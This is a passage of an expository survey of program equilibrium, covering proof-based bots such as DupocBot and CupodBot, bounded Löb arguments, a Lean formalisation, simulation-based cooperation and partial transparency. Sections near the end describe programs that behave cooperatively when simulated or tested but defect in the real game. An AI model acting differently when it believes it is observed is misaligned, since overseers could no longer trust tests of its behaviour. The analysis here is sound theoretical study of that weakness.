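To apply this to DupocBot, let *p*[*k*] be "DupocBot(*k*) cooperates with DupocBot(*k*)" and let *f*(*k*) = *k*. If a proof of *p*[*k*] fits within *k* characters, DupocBot(*k*) finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's condition holds. The theorem then gives a single proof that covers every *k* above the threshold. Applying that proof to a particular *k* only requires writing *k* down, which takes a number of characters roughly proportional to its logarithm. For large *k*, the resulting proof fits easily within *k* characters, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

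The proof system must be able to express every computable function, write *k* in about log *k* characters, and use abbreviations. It must also be able to verify any proof of *n* characters with another proof whose length is at most a constant multiple of *n*. Duclaux and colleagues show that a weaker limit on the verifying proof's length is enough, because the argument only has to verify proofs far shorter than *k*. In their system, that length is bounded by a polynomial of degree 16. Neither version gives the required size of *k*.

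### Suspicion and the benefit of the doubt

DupocBot is suspicious by default. CupodBot, "cooperate unless proof of defection", gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. Critch and colleagues analyse both, together with two programs that look for proofs of conditional statements. For large *k*, these are the results when each program meets its own copy:

| Program | Rule | Against its own copy |
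|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | cooperates if it proves that the opponent cooperates, otherwise defects | both cooperate |
| **CupodBot** | defects if it proves that the opponent defects, otherwise cooperates | both defect |
| **CIMCIC** | cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", otherwise defects | both cooperate |
| **DIMCID** | defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", otherwise cooperates | both defect |

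Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems the nicer program because, by soundness, it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. The reasoning is the same as for DupocBot, with the actions swapped. A proof that CupodBot defects would make it defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists, and both copies find it.

Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, although each might seem to be waiting for the other. CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot. Cooperation doesn't require certainty about the opponent's action. Critch and colleagues define a random variant of DupocBot that looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. The probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.8 when *q* is 0.9.

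Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions. Suppose two organisations each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will, and each has inspected the other's rules and staff. A signed statement predicting that both will cooperate could then be enough to make them do so, even though nothing enforces it. Organisations that cooperate mainly because they can't inspect each other are like CupodBot, and could begin to defect when they become transparent. Critch and colleagues suggest that such organisations consider changing their policies before they open up. This is an analogy, since no organisation has a rulebook from which its conduct could be derived the way DupocBot's can be derived in PA.

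The same paper lists ten open problems. Several are to find the result of a single match: DupocBot against CupodBot, CupodBot against CIMCIC, and DupocBot against DIMCID. Another is to determine whether a PrudentBot with limited searches exists. Others are to develop a bounded provability logic that keeps track of proof lengths, a version of the modal-agent calculator that reports how long each search must be, and an implementation of DupocBot that runs on an ordinary computer. One problem adds a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. The task is to find a program that aims for mutual cooperation, falls back on mutual defection, and encroaches only if both fail.

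### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot and CupodBot play each other, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They explain that the obvious argument for this doesn't work as it stands. The argument is that the programs are mirror images, so they should take opposite actions, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. But exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the two programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. If statements about cooperation had slightly shorter proofs than the matching statements about defection, one search could succeed where its mirror image failed.

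Duclaux and colleagues make the argument work by choosing a proof system with no such asymmetry. Their system, S, is PA with two extra symbols, c_C for cooperating and c_D for defecting. One axiom states that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which. S also includes this axiom with the two symbols exchanged. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and every symbol counts equally.

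Exchanging c_C and c_D throughout any proof in S gives a proof of the mirror-image statement with exactly the same length. The axioms of PA contain neither symbol, so they stay the same. The extra axiom becomes its mirror image, which is also an axiom. Each logical step remains valid because the rules of logic don't depend on which symbol appears. A statement therefore has a proof of at most *k* symbols if and only if its mirror image does.

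The remaining obstacle is that a statement refers to a program by its code number, and exchanging the symbols c_C and c_D doesn't change a number. Duclaux and colleagues solve this by giving each program a name that contains both symbols and evaluates to the program's code number. They choose the names so that exchanging the symbols in DupocBot's name produces CupodBot's.

The result of the match follows in a few steps:

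1. Suppose that DupocBot(*k*) plays *a* and CupodBot(*k*) plays *b*.
2. Exchange the two actions in both programs. DupocBot turns into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. Each search succeeds or fails as before, so each program now takes the opposite action. CupodBot therefore plays the opposite of *a* against DupocBot.
3. But this is the original match with the players listed in reverse order, and there CupodBot plays *b*. So *b* is the opposite of *a*.
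4. Either DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects, or the reverse. Soundness rules out the case in which DupocBot cooperates with a defector.

DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot's designer earns 5 and CupodBot's earns 0. This holds for every *k*. Both searches miss a true statement, because neither CupodBot's cooperation nor DupocBot's defection has a proof that fits within the limit.

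The conjecture covered every proof system that satisfies the efficiency conditions of Critch and colleagues. The new theorem covers the system S, in which the actions are perfectly interchangeable, and assumes that both programs have the same limit. If "cooperate" took more symbols to write than "defect", swapping the actions would change the lengths of proofs, and the argument would not work as given.

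### What Lean checked

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote their definitions and theorems in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines and about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. It covers soundness, the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the exchange of actions, and the outcomes of matches between the programs in their library. More than half of the lines help show that S can verify its own proofs using bounded resources. An earlier project by A. M. Berns had formalised the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues in Lean, but with unlimited proof searches.

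Language models wrote most of the Lean code, while the authors designed the definitions and the statements to prove. It doesn't matter who wrote a proof if the kernel accepts it, but the kernel can't check whether a definition captures what its authors meant, so a sceptical reader still has to examine the definitions. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions that everything else depends on, along with an existing library of mathematical logic.

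Their work also refutes an example in Critch and colleagues' paper. DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". For large *k*, it defects against every program, and it earns 5 against CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues had marked the CooperateBot match as easy and gave the answer as mutual cooperation, which seems right because CooperateBot never defects. But in logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. A short proof that DIMCID defects would make "I cooperate" provably false, and a few more symbols would extend it to a proof of the whole conditional, so DIMCID would defect. Since a short proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, Löb's theorem implies that there is a proof that it defects.

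That settles another of the open problems. DupocBot can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, because it doesn't, so both programs defect.

### Proving that a search fails

Some matches remain undecided because one program would have to prove that another program's search fails, and that proof can be longer than the search allows. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that looks for a proof, at most *k* symbols long, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false. It therefore defects, and the statement that it defects is true but has no proof of *k* symbols or fewer.

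The general question is whether S can prove, in about *n* symbols, that no proof of up to *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. S can prove this for any number *n* by checking every candidate, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that shows whether so short a proof exists. They determine the outcome of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs in their library. Each of the other nine has more than one possible outcome, depending on whether certain proofs fit within the limit. Showing that they do would also answer the general question. For CupodBot against CIMCIC, one of the ten open problems, three outcomes remain possible.

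This affects whether PrudentBot still works when its searches are limited. A bounded PrudentBot exists and defects against CooperateBot. But to cooperate with DupocBot, it needs a proof that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which is true only because DupocBot's search fails. If that proof fits within PrudentBot's limit, the two cooperate, and if it doesn't, they both defect. The same uncertainty affects PrudentBot against its own copy. Barasz and colleagues could avoid the problem by moving to PA+1. A bounded program can only raise its limit, and in the version that Duclaux and colleagues analyse, both of PrudentBot's searches have the same limit. PrudentBot's advantage over FairBot is therefore certain only against opponents it can exploit. Its cooperation with other provers, which was the reason for its careful design, still depends on an open problem.

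### Opaque programs

All these programs are a few lines long, and the results were worked out by people who already knew what they were looking for. A real opponent's program may be so large and tangled that DupocBot can't find a useful proof about it. DupocBot then defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated, and two designers who could each have got 3 get 1 instead.

Critch and colleagues see some merit in this. DupocBot rewards what they call *legible* cooperation, which others can verify, and doesn't reward opponents made of "spaghetti code". A designer who expects to meet DupocBots therefore has a reason to write a program that is easy to analyse. Duclaux and colleagues provide some evidence that DupocBot can shape a population this way. They started 1,000 simulated populations with random mixtures of eight programs and let the programs with higher payoffs spread. All 1,000 ended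 in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. When they added two programs that each cooperate with everybody except one named opponent, 97.5 per cent of the populations still reached full cooperation. But the payoffs don't account for the computation used to search for proofs, and none of the programs is hard to read. The simulations show that provers can do well among simple programs, but not whether a designer whose program has to be complicated could respond to the incentive.

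A separate difficulty is the amount of computation needed to search for proofs, which Oesterheld has raised as an objection to proof-based cooperation. The time needed to go through all texts in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10⁴⁰ texts of twenty characters. Duclaux and colleagues call such a search impractical and determine what their programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them.

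Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search makes no difference to Löb's theorem. If both programs begin with the text of the right proof, they finish in a fraction of a second. Checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one, so a designer could publish a proof of cooperation along with the program. This helps when somebody has already worked out the proof for that pair of programs, but it helps less when the opponent is unfamiliar, which is the case FairBot was meant to handle and CliqueBot couldn't. The open problem about running DupocBot on an ordinary computer includes the question of how far two implementations can differ before a practical search fails.

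Programs can be opaque to each other even when their code isn't tangled. DupocBot and CupodBot are both short and completely legible, but neither can prove what the other will do, because each program's action depends on the failure of its own proof search.

An agent could instead act on strong evidence that falls short of proof. Critch and colleagues argue that their results don't depend on formal logic as such. The agents need a language that can express numbers and computations, a way of deriving beliefs from other beliefs, and the ability to reason about those derivations and the resources they require. Critch and colleagues expect very general reasoners to have these, but leave it to later work to define "belief" precisely enough to prove it. The agents would also need a replacement for soundness, the guarantee that anything proved is true. That guarantee makes FairBot unexploitable,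 whereas an agent that cooperates when it is 95 per cent sure its opponent will cooperate will sometimes cooperate with a defector and earn 0.

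## Programs that cooperate after simulating the opponent

The most direct way to find out what a program will do is to run it. A copier runs its opponent and then makes the same move. Oesterheld tells Filan that this would be enough to get cooperation if one designer had to submit a program before the other. The second designer would see the copier, submit a program that cooperates with it, and earn 3 instead of 1.

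But two copiers playing each other run forever, because each simulation starts another before it reaches the instruction to output an action. FairBot avoids this loop because it can use a finite proof to determine what its opponent does, while a copier has to run its opponent.

### Cooperating at random

Oesterheld fixed the copier by adding an instruction to cooperate, with a small probability ε, without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, the program runs the opponent's program on its own source code and copies the resulting action. He calls it ε-grounded FairBot, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* implements it in a few lines of Python.

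Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Row's program cooperates at once with probability 0.05. Otherwise it runs Column's program, which either cooperates at once or runs Row's program. The probability that this chain is still going after *k* runs is (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks towards 0, so the chain ends with probability 1. Only about 0.6 per cent of chains last longer than 100 runs.

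The final run in the chain cooperates, because a chain can end only that way. Each earlier run copies the action of the run it started, so every run cooperates, back to the first. Both programs therefore always cooperate, although each run has only a 5 per cent chance of cooperating unprompted.

The chain always has a first run, and with probability 1 − ε a fresh chain follows it. The average length *L* of the chain therefore satisfies *L* = 1 + (1 − ε)*L*, which gives *L* = 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, each player's program needs 20 runs on average, including the first.

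Only one of the two programs needs the extra instruction, so a grounded program cooperates even with a plain copier. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) restates the result that the two programs may use different values of ε, one of which may be zero.

### What a defector can gain

A program that sometimes cooperates blindly gives the opponent a reason to defect. Suppose Column submits the grounded program, and Row submits a program that defects against it with probability *q*. Column's simulation of Row uses fresh random numbers, so Row's simulated action is independent of Row's real one. Column defects only if it runs the simulation and the simulated Row defects, which has probability *d* = (1 − ε)*q*. Row's expected payoff is

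3(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) + 0(1 − *q*)*d* + 5*q*(1 − *d*) + 1*qd* = 3 + 2*q* − 3*d* − *qd*.

Replacing *d* with (1 − ε)*q* gives

3 + *q*(2 − 3(1 − ε)) − (1 − ε)*q*².

This covers every halting program Row could submit, because only the program's probability of defecting matters. A program that always defects has *q* = 1 and earns 1 + 4ε, which exceeds 3 only if ε > ½.

The limit on ε is stricter if Row can defect occasionally. When the defection rate *q* is small, the *q*² term is negligible, so Row gains if 2 − 3(1 − ε) is positive, which means ε is above ⅓. When ε is ⅓ or less, both terms that depend on *q* are zero or negative, so Row doesn't gain by defecting at any rate.

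| ε | Row earns by always defecting | Row's best rate of defection | Row earns at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.20 | 0 | 3 |
| ⅓ | 2.33 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.60 | ⅙ | 3.02 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | ½ | 3.13 |

Two grounded programs with the same ε are therefore a program equilibrium if ε is above 0 and at most ⅓. Occasional defection is more tempting than constant defection because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, and a program that rarely defects usually meets a cooperator. In Oesterheld's note, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, so defecting gains 1 in both cases and the limit on ε is ⅔ whatever the rate of defection.

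Unlike FairBot, the grounded program is slightly exploitable. With ε = 0.05, it earns 0.95 against DefectBot, which earns 1.20. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers DefectBot's payoff to 1.04 but lengthens the average chain between two grounded programs to 100 runs.

### A repeated game inside a single move

The grounded program resembles *tit for tat*, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. In the grounded program, cooperating blindly corresponds to the first round, and copying a simulated action corresponds to a later one.

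The payoffs match as well. Take a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that ends after each round with probability 0.05, so it lasts 20 rounds on average. A player who always defects against tit for tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + 19 = 24. Multiplying by 0.05 gives 1.2, DefectBot's average payoff against the grounded program.

Oesterheld generalises the construction to other two-player games and other strategies. The designer chooses a strategy, consisting of an opening action and a rule for responding to the opponent's last action. The resulting program inherits properties of that strategy, including its exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can earn than the player.

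The construction works only for strategies that depend only on the opponent's last action. It excludes *grim trigger*, which defects forever once the opponent has defected. It also excludes *win-stay, lose-switch*, which repeats its own last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise. Both need more information than a single simulation provides, and starting several simulations brings back the problem of programs that never halt.

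### Why a third player breaks the program

With three players, a program would naturally simulate both opponents. If it does so with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average. When ε is 0.05, that average is 1.9, so the expected number of runs grows with each level of simulation.

Let *h* be the probability that a run halts. A run halts if it acts at once or if both of its simulations halt, so *h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*², whose solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues prove that for ε below ½, *h* is at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, this bound is about 5 per cent.

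Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids the branching and is enough in some games. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1 and each defector keeps 2. Programs that copy a random opponent sustain cooperation for ε up to ⅓. They don't need to know who defected first, because defecting in response punishes everybody.

In another of their games, the order of defections matters:

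- Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to every player, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone.
- Player 1 can cooperate, which changes nothing, punish player 2 by moving 3 from player 2 to player 3, or punish player 3 by moving 3 the other way.

If all three players cooperate, each earns 6. If player 2 alone defects, player 2 earns 11 and the others earn 3 each, so defecting gains player 2 5 points. Players 1 and 3 can each reduce player 2's payoff by 3 by defecting too, so both must defect to outweigh that gain.

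Suppose player 1 runs one simulation and sees player 3 defect. Player 3 may have defected unprovoked or may be punishing player 2. If player 1 punishes the wrong player, the one who defected unprovoked receives an extra payoff of 3. Cooper and colleagues show that the original program can't sustain full cooperation in this game, however player 1 divides the simulations between the two opponents.

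### Random time steps

Their solution is to make all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count *T*.
2. If *T* is 0, it plays its opening action.
3. Otherwise it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened copies of the sequence, with between one and *T* numbers missing from the front.
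4. It treats the results as the history of *T* earlier rounds and plays the action that its strategy prescribes after that history.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.05, so *T* is 3. The program first simulates all the programs on the sequence with those three numbers removed. That sequence starts with 0.02, so *T* is 0 and the simulated programs play their opening actions, which form round 1. Removing only the first two numbers gives round 2, and removing only the first gives round 3. The program then chooses its real action as if it were in round 4. The simulations are at most three levels deep, however many players there are.

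Because the program sees the full history, it can use strategies with long memories. In the three-player game, player 1 can cooperate until somebody defects and then punish the first defector, while players 2 and 3 cooperate until somebody defects and then defect themselves. If player 2 starts defecting, it gains 5 in that round and then earns 5 instead of 6 in every later round. On average (1 − ε)/ε rounds follow, or 19 with ε = 0.05, so player 2 loses more than it gains by defecting whenever ε is below ⅙.

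Cooper and colleagues prove that the correspondence with repeated games is exact when all players, or all but one, submit such a program with the same ε. Each player's expected payoff is then ε times their expected total payoff in the repeated game. This implies a folk theorem. For any payoffs that are feasible with correlation and give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff, some equilibrium of these programs produces them if ε is small enough. The shared sequence also provides the common randomness that Tennenholtz's programs lack.

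The theorem needs a rule about private random numbers, because a program that used them could behave one way in a simulation and another way in the real game. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, the simulation returns a special symbol instead of an action, and the other programs can punish this as they would a defection. But players may have innocent reasons to use private randomness, such as choosing a password, which is Oesterheld's example in the interview with Filan.

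If each program reruns every simulation, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs halt with probability 1. But most of the simulations are duplicates. Each round has only one distinct simulation per player, so a program that stores its results runs 57 simulations on average with three players and ε = 0.05.

The designers also have more to agree on than with the original program. Filan points out that the world has many public sources of randomness and that it isn't obvious which one to use or how to turn it into a test against ε. Oesterheld accepts this as a drawback of the new construction. Programs with different values of ε still halt, but they no longer correspond exactly to players in one repeated game. DiGiovanni and Clifton's earlier extension to more than two players, in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023), relies on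 a shared device that makes all programs at the same depth of simulation stop together.

### Without shared random numbers

A program can run the same procedure on a private random sequence and pass that sequence to the programs it simulates. The program still halts, but each program simulates a different history. Row's history may contain a defection by a third player while Column's doesn't, so only Row punishes.

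In the three-player game, this does no harm. If player 2 defects with probability *q*, each of the others independently detects it with probability at least (1 − ε)*q*. Each punishment lowers player 2's payoff by 3 whether or not the other also happens, so player 2's expected loss is at least 6(1 − ε)*q*. The gain from defecting is 5*q*, so player 2 still does worse by defecting when ε is below ⅙. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all games with this additive structure, covering payoffs that are feasible without correlation and strictly above the minimax.

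Other games need punishments that coincide. In one of their examples, three pirates share 30 gold pieces:

- If all three cooperate, each receives 10.
- If anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order receive 14 each, and everybody else receives nothing.
- If at least two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce a split that leaves each pirate with 9. A single lawyer can't stop a defector.

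With shared random numbers, the pirates can all cooperate in equilibrium, because when one defects, the other two both see it and hire lawyers. Without shared random numbers, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects with probability ¾, based on a random number that stays the same throughout any one opponent's simulations. Each opponent then sees pirate 1 defect either in every round or in none, so simulating more rounds reveals nothing more. Each detects the defection with probability at most ¾, independently of the other opponent and of what pirate 1 really does.

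If the other two pirates respond with lawyers, both hire one with probability ⁹⁄₁₆, and pirate 1 then receives 9. Otherwise pirate 1 receives 14 when defecting and 10 when cooperating, so it averages 10.75 across all cases. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Both averages exceed the 10 it receives under full cooperation, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium of these programs.

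A program that simulates its opponent more than once might do better. In a trust game that Cooper and colleagues analyse, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles the money, and player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 returns $4. If player 2 is greedy with probability *q*, player 2 earns (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*), which reaches $2.25 at *q* = ¼, more than the $2 from always being fair. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, player 2 earns (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is never more than $2. Running two simulations doesn't set off an ever-growing number of further simulations here, because player 2 can submit a program that simulates nobody.

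Cooper and colleagues therefore consider all *simulationist* programs, which use the other players' source code only by running it. A simulationist program may run the other programs on one another or on further simulationist programs. The definition excludes running an opponent on a program that compares texts, because the opponent's response could then reveal details of how a player's source code is worded.

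Even this larger class can't make all three pirates cooperate without shared random numbers. The proof assumes that programs can't punish an opponent by refusing to halt. It assigns each program a random time step, which is the depth of the simulations that program runs. It then uses the fact that a program can detect a deviation only if the deviation happens at an earlier time step than its own.

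1. Choose the latest time step *t* such that pirate 1's program reaches *t* or later with probability at least ¾. Let pirate 1 defect whenever this happens.
2. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 still averages at least ¾ × 14 = 10.5. They must therefore hire lawyers.
3. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability *p* and pirate 2 hires a lawyer with probability *s*. Even if pirate 3 always hires one, pirate 1 gains 4*p*(1 − *s*) − *s*. To prevent a gain, *s* must be at least 4*p*/(4*p* + 1), which is at least ¾ because *p* is.
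4. Pirate 2 can detect the defection only at time step *t* + 1 or later, so pirate 2's program must get that far with probability at least ¾.
5. Now let pirate 2 defect at *t* + 1 or later. By the same argument, pirate 1's program must reach *t* + 2 or later with probability at least ¾. But *t* was the latest time step for which this was true, which is a contradiction.

The payoff of 10 each is feasible without correlation and above every pirate's minimax payoff, so Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can reach it. Simulation alone therefore can't reach every payoff in his theorem. It is an open question exactly which payoffs it can reach.

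### Simulation compared with proof

Simulation and proof both avoid CliqueBot's sensitivity to spacing and wording. Oesterheld's note shows that the grounded program, which simulates its opponent, cooperates with the version of DupocBot that searches for proofs without a length limit. If there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates, DupocBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the grounded program, whether it cooperates without simulating or copies DupocBot's move. A proof that the grounded program cooperates would therefore make it cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

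PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot. The grounded program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot defects against it if it requires certain defection against DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore has PrudentBot require a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε.

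The grounded program needs at most one simulation against an opponent that simulates nobody, but two copies of it simulate each other about 1/ε times. Filan finds this somewhat wasteful, because two provers need only one proof. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random and skip the simulations. Finding a proof can also take far longer than 20 simulations.

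Simulation's advantage over proof is clearest when the opponent's program is opaque. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but a program can still run the network. One run is weaker evidence than a proof because it shows a single action, not how often the opponent would take it. The equilibrium still holds because an opponent that defects more often is also seen defecting in simulation more often.

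### When a program can tell that it is simulated

All of these results assume that a program can't detect when it is being simulated. A program that could detect this could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game. It would then earn 5 against the grounded program, which would earn 0.

In the models, the assumption that a program can't tell whether it is being simulated holds because simulated and real programs both receive source code and random numbers as input. Cooper and colleagues compare the program's position to that of a player in a repeated game who doesn't know which round is the last. The assumption can fail if the random sequence is finite. Players without a public source of randomness could each put a random seed in their program and combine the seeds to generate a shared sequence, but seeds of fixed length allow only finitely many sequences, so there is a highest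 possible time step. A program that detected it was on that step could safely defect, because nobody would be simulating it. Longer seeds make this step harder to find and reduce the gain from exploiting it.

The same uncertainty can give a program a reason to cooperate with CooperateBot, which it could otherwise exploit for a payoff of 5. Oesterheld describes to Filan a player who randomises over a hierarchy of programs. The lowest is CooperateBot, the next cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and each higher one tests how the opponent treats the program below it. A program facing CooperateBot may therefore be inside one of these tests, and if it defects there, the real opponent won't cooperate with it. Filan objects that people do submit naive programs to tournaments, and Oesterheld guesses that around 30 per cent of entries don't work. He would mostly try to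 exploit such entries in a tournament, but would be more careful if he knew that whoever wrote the opponent had published on program equilibrium.

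## Partly visible code, private information and uncertain opponents

The programs discussed so far receive their opponent's complete source code. Most real players know less about each other. A customer may be able to query a company's AI model without seeing its internal workings, or may know only which company built it. Players may also have private information about their own strengths and payoffs. Even two players who can read everything may have different agreements in mind.

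### Beliefs in place of code

Duclaux and colleagues replace the opponent's code with a probability distribution over the programs that the opponent might have submitted. Both players choose from a finite set of programs that both of them know. A *transparency map* τ₁ gives, for each program π₂ that player 2 could submit, the belief that player 1's program receives. The map τ₂ does the same for player 2's program. Player 1's payoff is then

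U₁(π₁, π₂) = u₁( run(π₁ ‖ τ₁(π₂)), run(π₂ ‖ τ₂(π₁)) ).

If each map assigns probability 1 to the program the opponent submitted, this is the ordinary program game. If each map gives the same belief whatever the opponent submits, the programs get no information about each other, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game. Many maps lie in between, such as one that reveals only which company wrote the opponent's program.

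A program designed for full visibility needs a rule for acting on such a belief. Duclaux and colleagues' version of DupocBot checks each program the belief allows, searching for a proof that it would cooperate. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least a threshold α, which they call the caution parameter.

Suppose α is 0.8, and the belief gives 0.9 to programs that pass and 0.1 to DefectBot. The program cooperates, and if its opponent is DefectBot, it earns 0. The program therefore lacks DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation, even though every proof it found is correct. The proofs also describe what each candidate would do if it knew for certain whom it was facing, while the real opponent acts on a belief of its own.

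### Deviations that nobody can see

Some maps reveal a good deal about a program without making cooperation any easier. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program π the player might submit, every belief μ that program might receive, and every action x, there is another program ρ such that

- the opponent's program receives the same belief about ρ as about π, and
- ρ plays x when it receives μ.

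In other words, the player can change what the program does without changing what the opponent sees. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which nobody randomises over programs, are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. The proof is short:

1. Take a pure program equilibrium in which player 1's program plays a₁ and player 2's program plays a₂.
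2. Let x be player 1's best action against a₂. By assumption, some program ρ plays x here and looks the same to player 2's program as the one player 1 submitted.
3. If player 1 submits ρ instead, player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays a₂. Player 1 now earns u₁(x, a₂).
4. In equilibrium this can't be an improvement, so a₁ was already a best reply to a₂.
5. The same argument applies to player 2, so a₁ and a₂ form a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

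Conversely, if two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game, the programs that always play them form a program equilibrium under any transparency map.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only outcome left is mutual defection. One player whose deviations are undetectable is enough to rule out cooperation. Steps 1 to 4 show that this player defects in any pure equilibrium. The other player would then earn 0 by cooperating and at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so they defect too, even if their own program is fully visible.

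Whether the theorem applies depends on what the signal reveals. A player might learn the length, author and language of the opponent's program and still be unable to support cooperation, if every cooperative program has a defecting counterpart with the same length, author and language. The theorem does not apply under full visibility, because no two programs look alike. For a map to allow undetectable deviations, every group of programs that look alike must contain at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, such a map can therefore produce at most four different beliefs.

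Testing has the same weakness. If a player sees only how an opponent's program behaves on a set of test inputs, the opponent can submit a program that passes every test and behaves differently on all other inputs. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter this only if a program can't tell test inputs from those of the real game. Simulation-based cooperation requires the same condition.

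### How much a program has to see

The theorem gives a condition under which partial visibility achieves nothing, but not how much visibility is enough when the condition fails. Duclaux and colleagues explored this computationally, using a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They gave the threshold rule to each of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and several that simulate the opponent against a test program.

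Each program receives a belief spread over all eight candidates, with more weight on those that resemble the real opponent. In one family of maps, two programs are similar if they take the same action against most opponents, and in the other, if few edits turn the structure of one program's code into the other's. To compare the two families, Duclaux and colleagues define a transparency level *t* as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits of uncertainty, so at *t* = 0.5 a signal removes an average of one and a half bits.

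They varied *t* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step they computed every equilibrium among the eight programs and simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs spread. These are the lowest levels at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

| Caution α | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
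| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. With behavioural signals, a caution of 0.8 and a level of 0.47, both players defect in every equilibrium. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycle and both players cooperate about a fifth of the time.

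More cautious programs need to see more of an opponent's code before they cooperate. At a caution of 1, DupocBot cooperates only if every candidate opponent passes its check. Below full transparency, it always assigns some probability to DefectBot, which fails the check, so DupocBot doesn't cooperate.

These numbers are based on the assumption that DupocBot can't prove, within its proof-length limit, that another search fails. This affects the outcome for two pairs of programs. If DupocBot can prove it, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears at some low levels of transparency and then disappears again.

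The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. The real opponent always resembles itself most, so at any level above 0 the belief gives it the largest probability. A program that always picked the likeliest candidate would identify its opponent every time, even at a level of 0.01. The experiments therefore show how much transparency is enough for programs that use the stated probabilities as given. A program designed to account for how the map works could manage with much less transparency.

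### A single number for similarity

A program might learn only how similar the opponent is to itself. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues model this by giving each program a single number that measures the similarity, to which it responds with a probability of cooperating. CliqueBot fits this model because it cooperates only at perfect similarity. Oesterheld and colleagues say that CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, also fits, but that FairBot and the simulation-based programs do not.

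Whether a looser standard works depends on how similarity is measured. Suppose each player submits a threshold *s* and cooperates if the similarity is at least *s*, where the similarity of two players is 1 minus the difference between their thresholds. If both choose 0.9, their similarity is 1 and they cooperate. But if one player switches to 0.96, the similarity falls to 0.94. The opponent still cooperates, while the player who switched defects and earns 5. A suitable increase works the same way against any threshold below 1, so cooperation is stable only if both players require a similarity of 1, which brings back CliqueBot's fragility.

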